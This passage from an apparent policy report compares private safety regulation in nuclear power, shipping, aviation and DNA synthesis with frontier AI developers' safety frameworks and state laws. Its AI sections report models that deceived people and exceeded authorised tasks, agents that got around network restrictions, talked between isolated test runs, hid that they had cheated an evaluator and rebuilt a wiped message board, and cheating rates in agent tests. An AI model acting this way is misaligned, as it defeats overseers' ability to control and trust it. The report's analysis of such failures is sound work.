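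For losses that the mutual could not cover, Trout and colleagues suggest government support and catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Trout has also proposed that the government charge developers premiums based on the danger they create, even for disasters that nobody could insure, such as human extinction. These premiums would work like a tax on risk. In the example, a developer that paid the full expected cost of its risk would adopt the safeguard immediately, because doing so would save it $1 billion a year. However, officials would have to distinguish a developer with a 0.2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe from one with a 0.1 per cent chance. If they charged both the same premium, the safeguard would again cost the developer more than it saved.

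## When have private rules controlled catastrophic hazards?

The owners of American nuclear plants insure one another through a mutual insurer and send engineers to inspect one another's plants. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which organises these inspections, is probably the best-known success of private regulation in a dangerous industry. Private companies also help to regulate ships, aircraft and synthetic DNA, with more mixed results.

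| | Nuclear plants (INPO) | Ships (classification societies) | Boeing 737 MAX | Synthetic DNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who wrote the rules** | INPO, in addition to federal rules | The societies, in addition to treaties | The federal regulator | An industry consortium |
| **Who inspected** | INPO staff and engineers from other plants | A society that the shipowner chose and paid | Largely Boeing employees acting for the regulator | Suppliers screened their own orders |
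| **Sanction** | Shame among peers, dearer insurance or none | Loss of class, and with it insurance and cargo | Refusal or loss of certification | Exclusion from the consortium |
| **The state's part** | Could close any plant | Port inspections; later, EU oversight of the societies | Could ground the aircraft but depended on Boeing for information | Voluntary guidance, then conditions on research money |
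| **Result** | No reactor meltdown since 1979 | Far fewer large oil spills, for several reasons | Two crashes and 346 deaths | Most of the market screens, but unevenly |

### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Little radiation escaped, but the whole industry suffered. Utilities cancelled about 100 planned plants, according to *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, a presentation by a former nuclear executive (Wallace, 2011). Most of these utilities had nothing to do with the accident. The industry's leaders founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations less than six months after the accident.

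INPO evaluates each nuclear plant about every two years. A team that includes engineers from other utilities spends around two weeks on site, watching the control-room crew handle simulated emergencies and following maintenance staff at work. The visitors run similar plants, so they know where people are tempted to take shortcuts. INPO gives the plant a score from 1 (best) to 5, and at a yearly meeting the industry's chief executives see how the plants compare. The head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues who could lose their own plants if that one melts down. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the first in-depth account of these reforms, takes its title from this shared danger.

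INPO membership is voluntary, but leaving would be difficult. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires operators to insure their plants against damage. Many buy this cover from a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires its members to join INPO (Trout 2024, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*). An operator that left INPO would therefore risk losing its insurance, and without insurance it could lose its licence.

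Operators also share the cost of harm to outsiders. If the damage exceeds a plant's own liability policy, every reactor owner in the country must contribute, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that the Price-Anderson Act limits the industry's total liability to the insurance available to it. Victims of a larger accident would depend on Congress for compensation beyond that limit.

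Peer pressure sometimes failed until the regulator acted. INPO criticised the management of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, for years without getting it to improve. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that senior management was to blame, and the company soon replaced its leaders.

The industry's record since 1979 is good. American reactors produced a little over half of their full-power output in 1980 and have produced about 90 per cent since the early 2000s. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor each year to less than one. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho 2026) cites modelling from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which INPO accounts for part of both improvements.

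Wallace counts 400 reactor-years of operation before Three Mile Island, and American reactors have run for more than 4,000 since without another meltdown. At the earlier rate, there would have been about ten more. But a rate estimated from one accident is very uncertain, and the NRC tightened its own rules after 1979, so nobody knows how many accidents INPO prevented.

INPO has missed serious problems too. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the cooling water. Neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed the corrosion in time, and the NRC had let the owner postpone an inspection that would have revealed it.

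Critics also object to INPO's secrecy. INPO's managers argue, plausibly, that operators admit more when the public cannot read the reports, but people who live near a plant cannot find out its score. In 1992 a federal appeals court rejected a campaign group's demand that the NRC release the INPO reports it held.

### Certifiers that insurers and ports can check

Marine insurers in eighteenth-century London wanted to know which ships were likely to sink, so they paid surveyors to grade them. Their list grew into Lloyd's Register, the first classification society. Classification societies write technical rules for hulls and machinery, survey ships during construction and regularly afterwards, and confirm that they are "in class", meaning that they meet the rules. A ship that loses its class can hardly get insurance or cargo. Many flag states, the countries where owners register their ships,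 also authorise these societies to issue the safety certificates that treaties require.

The first ship surveyors worked for the insurers, who would pay if a ship sank. Today the shipowner chooses and pays the classification society, so owners can shop for lenient certifiers, the same problem that undermined Gujarat's pollution audits.

In December 1999 the *Erika*, a 24-year-old tanker, broke in two off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. The year before, its owner had switched classification societies to RINA, the Italian company that later certified the Ali Enterprises factory. A RINA surveyor found corrosion on the ship less than a month before it sank, but kept it in class, with closer measurements due by January. In November 2002 the *Prestige*, a tanker of similar age classed by the American Bureau of Shipping, broke up off Spain and spilled about three times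 as much.

The people and governments that paid for the damage had no contract with either classification society. French courts convicted RINA over the *Erika* and held it liable for damages along with the oil company Total. Spain spent ten years suing the American Bureau of Shipping in New York and lost because it could not show that the society had been reckless. How well outsiders were protected therefore depended heavily on which country's courts heard the case.

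After the *Prestige* sank, the European Parliament demanded inspections that give "reliable information about the real state of ships", according to the European Commission's (2005) proposal for new rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 391/2009* (2009) makes the Commission responsible for monitoring the classification societies that member states use. The Commission can fine a society or withdraw its recognition, and its inspectors can examine ships and files whatever flag the ship flies. An owner can still change societies, but escaping a strict surveyor is harder because the old society must hand over the ship's full history and the new one must complete any overdue surveys before it issues certificates.

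More than 50 classification societies exist, and the EU recognises 11 of them, according to *Classification societies*, a guide from the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA). EMSA's inspectors visit the societies' offices around the world, and its *Chronological list of inspections of Recognised Organisations* (2026) includes recent visits to Dubai, Gdansk and Shanghai. Port officials also board foreign ships, detain unsafe ones and publish how often each society's ships fail. These port inspections work like Gujarat's back-checks because someone the owner did not choose examines the ship itself.

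Large tanker spills fell from about 25 a year in the 1970s to fewer than two a year in the 2010s. Much of this decline came before the 2009 rules, and governments had also required double hulls, so the figures cannot show how much the societies or their new supervisors contributed.

### When Boeing's employees worked for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify a new aircraft design before American airlines can fly it. The FAA has too few engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf. At Boeing, for example, these employees know the aircraft better than any outsider, but they are paid by the company whose design they approve.

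Boeing developed the 737 MAX in a hurry after Airbus began selling a more efficient aircraft in 2010. It wanted existing 737 pilots to fly the MAX without simulator training, and promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if its pilots needed any. But the MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down on a signal from a single sensor. Boeing asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed without knowing that Boeing had made the software much more powerful.

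In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, while federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four. Business Jet Traveler reports that a congressional committee found Boeing had kept this result from the FAA and its customers, though no rule required Boeing to share it. The committee also found cases in which Boeing employees acting for the FAA did not tell the agency about their safety concerns. One raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016, but the FAA never heard about them.

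In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, an automated flight-control system, on a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia, and 189 people died in the crash. The FAA then estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet without a fix, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people, and the FAA grounded the model only after many other countries had done so.

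Official inquiries disagreed about delegation. A report by the Democratic majority staff of the House Transportation Committee (2020) found "repeated and serious failures" by Boeing and the FAA, and the committee's earlier findings described inherent conflicts of interest among the employees who did certification work. A committee of experts appointed by the Transportation Department concluded the same year that delegation was sound and needed only improvement. Flying had become very safe during decades of delegation, which lends some support to the experts' conclusion, but delegation is dangerous when the regulator no longer knows enough to question what the company tells it.

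Under a law Congress passed in 2020, the FAA now approves the individual company employees who act for it, and manufacturers must disclose more about systems such as MCAS. Before the law passed, the agency had taken back the final check of each new MAX. It began sharing that work with Boeing again in September 2025.

### DNA suppliers on an honour system

Biologists order synthetic DNA online from companies that make it and post it to them. In 2006 a Guardian reporter had a short piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat, as EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) recounts. In 2009 five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Its members compare each order with the DNA of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is.

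Those five companies had about 80 per cent of the world's capacity for making genes, according to Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* (2009). By 2022 the consortium had 23 members, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, has also estimated its market share at 80 per cent. But *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. Both figures can be true because most suppliers are small, and some may screen without publicising it.

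A malicious buyer of DNA needs only one careless supplier. Partial coverage can still deter buyers who don't know which suppliers screen, but *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, from the American think tank IFP, estimates that about 80 per cent of suppliers would have to screen to reduce the risk meaningfully, a level of coverage that would be excellent for most private rules.

Consortium membership is also weak evidence of good screening. EBRC notes that companies had to demonstrate their screening to join but did not have to pass another test afterwards. In an experiment that Zakaria and colleagues cite, nearly all the suppliers tested, including nearly all the consortium members, filled orders that should have raised questions.

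Honest customers gain nothing from screening, and suppliers that skip it can charge less and deliver faster. Members have therefore begun asking for regulation. In The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, a supplier calls for national standards and consequences for companies that ignore them. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) warn in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that large suppliers might also gain from rules that small rivals struggle to afford.

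On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that will require researchers who receive federal life-science money to buy DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must use screening software that NIST, a federal standards agency, has verified. NIST will also test suppliers by posing as an attacker. Researchers who break the rules can lose funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*.

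The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, which do an estimated quarter of American research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Two bills in Congress would make screening compulsory for all suppliers to American customers. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt its own mandate in 2027, with fines of up to 5 per cent of a company's yearly revenue. Britain's guidance is voluntary, and a bill in New Zealand has stalled.

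### Would INPO's conditions hold for frontier AI?

INPO had few members, and they expected any accident to hurt them all. Its inspectors were experts with full access, and a public regulator could close a plant that ignored them. Shipping companies did not share risk in this way and relied more on outside checks, so the case that these conditions matter rests mostly on one industry in one country.

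Frontier AI has few developers. Six companies signed the White House accord, far fewer than the nuclear utilities that founded INPO. But an American industry body would not cover developers in China and could not inspect everyone who modifies an open-weight model. DNA synthesis also looked concentrated at first, yet hundreds of smaller suppliers now matter.

It is less certain that one AI developer's accident would hurt all the others. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany decided to close all its nuclear plants, including well-run ones. After the 737 MAX crashes, Airbus gained ground on Boeing. An AI accident could have either effect. Rivals might profit from a moderate accident, because the disgraced developer's customers could switch to their models within days. All developers would lose if an accident was bad enough for governments to restrict frontier AI as a whole.

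The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill thought drilling companies' fortunes were linked closely enough that they needed a body like INPO. It wrote that an industry's reputation may "ultimately turn on its lowest-performing members", as quoted in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*. The oil industry put its new safety centre inside the American Petroleum Institute, its main lobby group. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, also belonged to a trade association. INPO does not lobby, which makes it easier to believe that its inspectors are not protecting the industry's image.

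Full access would be harder to arrange in AI. Nuclear utilities ran similar reactors from a few manufacturers and had little to hide from visiting engineers, whereas a Google engineer inspecting OpenAI could learn valuable secrets. An independent evaluator or a mutual insurer could employ the inspectors instead. These inspectors would need at least the access to model weights and internal records that Brundage and colleagues reserve for their higher audit levels. They would also need to know what good practice looks like. INPO's inspectors could compare a control-room crew with hundreds of others, while AI evaluators still disagree about which test results indicate danger.

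Japan is the clearest example of why private rules need a credible threat of government enforcement, because peer review there did not make up for a regulator that would not act. Tokyo Electric, which ran the Fukushima plant, belonged to the World Association of Nuclear Operators, an international body that conducts peer reviews. A parliamentary inquiry found that the company and its regulator had colluded to avoid stricter safety rules.

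The AI Act lets the European Commission order a developer to withdraw a dangerous general-purpose model from the EU market. If developers believe the Commission would do so, they have some reason to listen to private inspectors first. No American law requires a licence to train a frontier model, so no regulator can revoke one the way the NRC can revoke a nuclear operator's licence.

The largest difference between nuclear utilities and frontier AI developers is competition. When INPO began, most nuclear utilities were regional monopolies that did not compete with each other for customers, and state regulators usually let them recover safety costs through electricity bills. Safety measures also partly paid for themselves by preventing emergency shutdowns, the simplest of which cost about $10 million each, according to an INPO executive quoted by Camacho. Frontier developers do compete for customers,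 as Boeing did with Airbus, so a safeguard that delays the next model can reduce their sales.

Competition is now testing INPO itself. Camacho reported in April 2026 that only one of nine companies in a federal programme to build new types of reactor quickly had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. Many of the new companies come from Silicon Valley, and several said they might join later. One, Aalo Atomics, said it was "too early" to commit before it knew how the NRC would supervise small reactors. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, praises INPO's inspections as "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", and has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify fewer NRC inspections. That argument is weakest for companies that have not joined INPO, and fewer NRC inspections would also give them less reason to join.

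## Have private commitments bound frontier AI developers?

Frontier AI developers have no INPO, but the leading ones have written safety rules for themselves. In these frontier safety frameworks, a developer names dangerous abilities, sets a threshold for each, and promises safeguards or a halt once a model crosses it. For example, a developer may decide that a model needs extra safeguards if it can help someone with a biology degree make a biological weapon. If tests show that a new model has this ability, the developer adds filters against dangerous requests and better security against theft. If these don't work well enough, it withholds the model. The developer sets the threshold, runs the tests and judges the results itself.

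In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one of the people who devised the idea with METR in 2023 says the aim was to create "forcing functions". A company that had publicly called its next model unsafe without better security would have to hurry to build that security. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, when 16 companies at a summit in Seoul promised to write their own.

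### What three developers promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July and was still current on 2 December. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company began rewriting the framework in August 2026. Google DeepMind's terms below come from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

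| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangers with thresholds** | Chemical and biological weapons (two levels); misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research; misaligned AI |
| **Main promise** | Maintain safeguards and publish a risk report every three to six months | At the "High" level, safeguards before release; at "Critical", safeguards during development too | Managers must approve a written safety case before release |
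| **Way out** | Promises to delay only in certain competitive situations | May lower its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones | May depend on whether other developers adopt similar rules |

Cyberattacks are not among Anthropic's thresholds, although its models broke into other organisations' systems in 2026.

Anthropic's promise to delay covers only "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or have probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. The promise also applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every rival with one has contained the catastrophic risks. If a rival has a highly capable model and poor safeguards, neither condition holds, and Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause. It has therefore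 made no firm promise to delay in a close race with a careless rival, when a developer has the strongest reason to cut corners.

### Which revisions loosened the promises?

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk and allowed itself to respond to a careless rival by lowering its safeguards | Looser |
| May 2025 | Anthropic stopped requiring its current level of security to withstand sophisticated insiders | Looser |
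| September 2025 | Google DeepMind added manipulation and extended safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses | Tighter |
| February 2026 | Anthropic made its promise to stop depend on competitors, but introduced regular risk reports and public safety goals | Looser on stopping, tighter on disclosure |
| April 2026 | Anthropic allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect its public mission, to demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Tighter |
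| July 2026 | Anthropic narrowed its threshold for automated research and let fewer staff see unredacted risk reports, but had to disclose each redaction | Looser on the threshold, mixed on disclosure |

The most important revision came in February. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The February version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

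Anthropic is right about this collective action problem, but the problem was just as visible in 2023, when the company made the stronger promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company broke promises that many people had based important decisions on. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI considers it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

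The July revision shows how much can depend on a definition. If AI progress would have slowed to half its speed, but AI tools doubled it and kept the pace constant, Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the overall pace has not increased and may not do so. A week after the revision took effect, Anthropic had models that may have crossed its early warning threshold anyway, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

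### When a rule delayed a model

The best evidence that private standards can stop a release comes from OpenAI, which shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026 (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

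OpenAI gave up a product launch despite fierce competition, so its standard was more than public relations. However, a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and OpenAI might have held it back for its customers' sake. The case is therefore weaker evidence of what the company would do if a model served customers well but endangered other people. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the interruption was also short.

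OpenAI has accepted other burdens. In September it announced that an earlier Astra model was its first to reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Constantin puts the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20 per cent of computing power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes beyond release decisions. It argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. But OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and was still working on the rules.

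On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This step is also costly. It protects the public from misuse of the unreleased models, but a pause in general release does not by itself stop a company from training models or using them internally.

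Tests by the security start-up Gray Swan suggest that what developers do makes a large difference. In early December its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) published how often AI agents cheated in 25 scenarios:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
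| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The low rate for GPT-6.2 Astra is consistent with OpenAI having fixed some of its predecessor's problems, though the table cannot show that the shelving caused it. The rates for Google's two models differ almost eightfold under the same company framework, so having a framework does not guarantee good behaviour. xAI has also published a framework. Cheating on tasks is only a rough guide to catastrophic risk, because a model that rarely cheats could still help a customer plan an attack.

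### When safeguards failed unnoticed

A developer can break a promise without deciding to. Anthropic promises to maintain filters, called classifiers, against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. In August 2026 it disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in that protection, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report for security specialists. The new duty to publish risk reports probably helped outsiders learn of the gap, but by then the safeguard had failed for most of a year.

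OpenAI was slow to understand the incident that ended at Hugging Face. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that between May and July, OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions, communicated between test runs meant to be separate, and tried to hide that they had cheated an evaluator. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July. OpenAI wiped the agents' message board, but they built another within days of the tests restarting.

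The same summer, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Outsiders cannot easily settle such a dispute because the framework leaves staffing to the company.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models "very low" in February and low in its August risk report. METR assessed the August rating in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk as of July was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or how it had trained the models to behave.

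The distinction matters because models are becoming more capable, and safeguards that are adequate now could fail once models learn to get around them. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

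METR relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Encouragingly, Anthropic redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff the inside access Amodei had proposed in September, along with office space and company hardware (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

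METR's greater access did not give the public more evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is reasonable, because publishing a faster way to train models would worsen the race between developers, but readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

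METR also has no power to act on what it finds, so Anthropic can proceed despite a critical review. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that at most laboratories an outsider "can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything".

### How well do companies keep their word?

In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues graded 16 companies on the voluntary commitments they had made to the White House in 2023, using only what the companies had disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, but the average was about 53 per cent. For securing model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. Some companies may have had good security that they kept secret, so the scores may understate actual compliance.

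Lily Stelling and colleagues examined the text of 12 companies' safety frameworks later that year, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Almost none of the companies had put a number on the risk they would tolerate or specified which AI capabilities would make them pause development, which makes the frameworks easy to comply with.

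Anthropic now publicly grades its own progress on its safety goals. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 Anthropic finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, almost three months early. The company tested the system against the combined findings of outsiders paid to look for such flaws. A goal with a deadline and a point of comparison is much easier to check than a promise to be careful, even when the company does the grading.

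### Can developers make rules together?

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum supports safety research and publishes guidance on subjects such as testing for biological risks. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats, worrying new capabilities and weaknesses in their models. If one member discovers a trick that defeats its safety filters, the others can check whether it works on their own models.

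The Forum does not inspect its members as INPO does, and it cannot fine them or delay a model's release. A member that left would lose useful information and some goodwill, but not its insurance or its right to operate. The Forum can therefore spread practices that members already want but cannot make a reluctant member adopt an expensive one.

In late 2026 the largest developers began to discuss stronger limits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation with "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change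 over time.

Such an agreement needs a measure that everyone accepts. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the *n* words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8. The product is 1/16, so the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity takes little computation to calculate and usually falls as developers train larger models on more text.

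Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software without making it better at predicting text, so a limit on perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Kaplan also thinks developers could easily game the measure, for example by making a model slightly worse at predicting the test text while leaving its dangerous abilities intact.

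Kaplan's objections rule out perplexity as the only measure. But tests of specific abilities also become outdated, so developers may need several measures and an outsider who can change them. So far the exchange has produced figures and an offer of help, but no agreed limit.

### Would a joint slowdown break competition law?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, bans unreasonable restraints of trade. Courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices or restrict output without considering their benefits, but they judge most joint technical standards by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. Sharing a test for biological risks is therefore fairly safe legally for developers, while privately agreeing that nobody will release a new model before June is much riskier. Customers who sued successfully could collect three times their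 losses.

Good intentions are a weak defence under competition law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineers' rule against competitive bidding, although the engineers argued that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The European Union fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in 2021 because they had agreed with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. That case shows why competition authorities distrust rivals who jointly decide how good their products should be. AI developers would be doing something similar if they agreed to limit capabilities, though for a better purpose.

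In 2023, Anthropic asked American regulators for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination the law allows. Such guidance would help developers share information and use common tests, but it would not bind a court in a customer's lawsuit. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* now calls for governments to "facilitate monitoring and coordination" alongside collective action by developers.

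A narrow exemption from antitrust law could let AI developers slow down together without forcing any of them to join. The Defense Production Act provides a model. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has approved. Officials attend the meetings, competition authorities monitor the agreement, and it expires unless the government renews it. The government used this procedure for medical supplies during the Covid pandemic. A version for AI could cover safety tests and delays but exclude prices, wages and the division of customers.

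### How California and New York harden private rules

California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework since January 2026. The law covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each company must explain how it sets thresholds, tests models, applies safeguards and manages risks from internal use. The state's Attorney General can now enforce these formerly voluntary promises by seeking a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a company breaks its own framework.

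The developer still decides what to promise, and the penalty gives it a reason to promise less. Anthropic says in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it handles laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so the policy's stronger language about catastrophic risk may lie outside what California can enforce. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports a complaint by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, that Anthropic's compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defends the separate document as necessary for flexibility, which is useful when the science changes but also lets a company keep its most demanding promises out of reach of the courts.

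New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes similar duties. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers must publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. California normally allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The bill New York's legislature first passed would also have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the ban was dropped in negotiations with the governor.

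The reporting duties have gaps as well. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident if it causes death or injury. Some deception by a model counts even without an injury, but not if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. A developer may therefore not have to report that a model broke into another company's computers during a test if nobody was hurt. The reporting deadline also runs from the discovery of an incident, so it would have done little to make OpenAI understand the incident in May rather than July.

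Neither law sets a maximum level of danger, specifies the tests or requires a developer to stop. The company makes these decisions, even where Illinois will add a yearly audit or the White House accord calls for outside evaluators.

### Who remains outside?

Neither law requires a developer below the revenue threshold to publish a framework, even if its model is dangerous. The laws can cover foreign developers, but California would struggle to collect a fine from a Chinese company with no property or staff in the state. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. They promised measures such as safety teams and testing, but did not name model abilities that would make them halt development.

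The best open-weight models come from China and are some months behind the leading American ones. Once the weights are public, anyone can remove the safeguards, so a framework helps only if the developer tests the model before release and decides to keep the weights private. If an open-weight model reaches a dangerous threshold six months after a closed one, the closed developer's safeguards have given the world about six months to prepare.

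## Are private rules legitimate, and do they displace public law?

Voters can replace legislators who pass a bad safety law, but they cannot vote out an ISO committee or a developer's board. Political scientists usually judge such rule-makers on three grounds: who takes part, how fair the procedure is, and how good the results are. A private body can do well on one and badly on another. INPO gives a nuclear plant's neighbours no vote and keeps its reports secret, so its claim to legitimacy depends almost entirely on the industry's safety record. The FSC divides its votes carefully among rival interests, but the evidence that it slows deforestation is weak.

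### An ISO committee that writes AI standards

The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, which wrote ISO/IEC 42001, has roughly 40 participating member countries. Each has an equal vote, so Luxembourg's counts as much as China's. About half of the members are European, and only a few are African or Latin American.

A list of countries does not show who employs the experts. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, examined the European committee that drafts standards under the AI Act. Of the 143 members it identified, a little over half worked for companies or consultancies and about one in ten for civil society groups. ISO's committee may differ, but it draws its experts from many of the same national bodies.

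Fees explain only part of this imbalance. Britain's standards body lets experts join its committees for free, while Germany's usually charges companies more than €1,000 a year. Paying for an expert's time costs far more. If a charity pays an expert €500 a day to work on a standard one day a week, 46 weeks a year, it will spend €69,000 over three years, not including travel. Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, note that large companies often employ specialists who work only on standards. Those specialists can respond to every proposal and submit many of their own.

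ISO's procedure is fairer than the makeup of its membership. Committees have to consider objections and try to reconcile them, and national bodies can appeal. Consensus requires that no important group maintains its opposition on a matter of substance, although it does not require unanimity. However, the meetings are closed, so outsiders cannot easily find out who argued for a weak clause. They also have to pay about 200 Swiss francs to read the published standard, ISO/IEC 42001.

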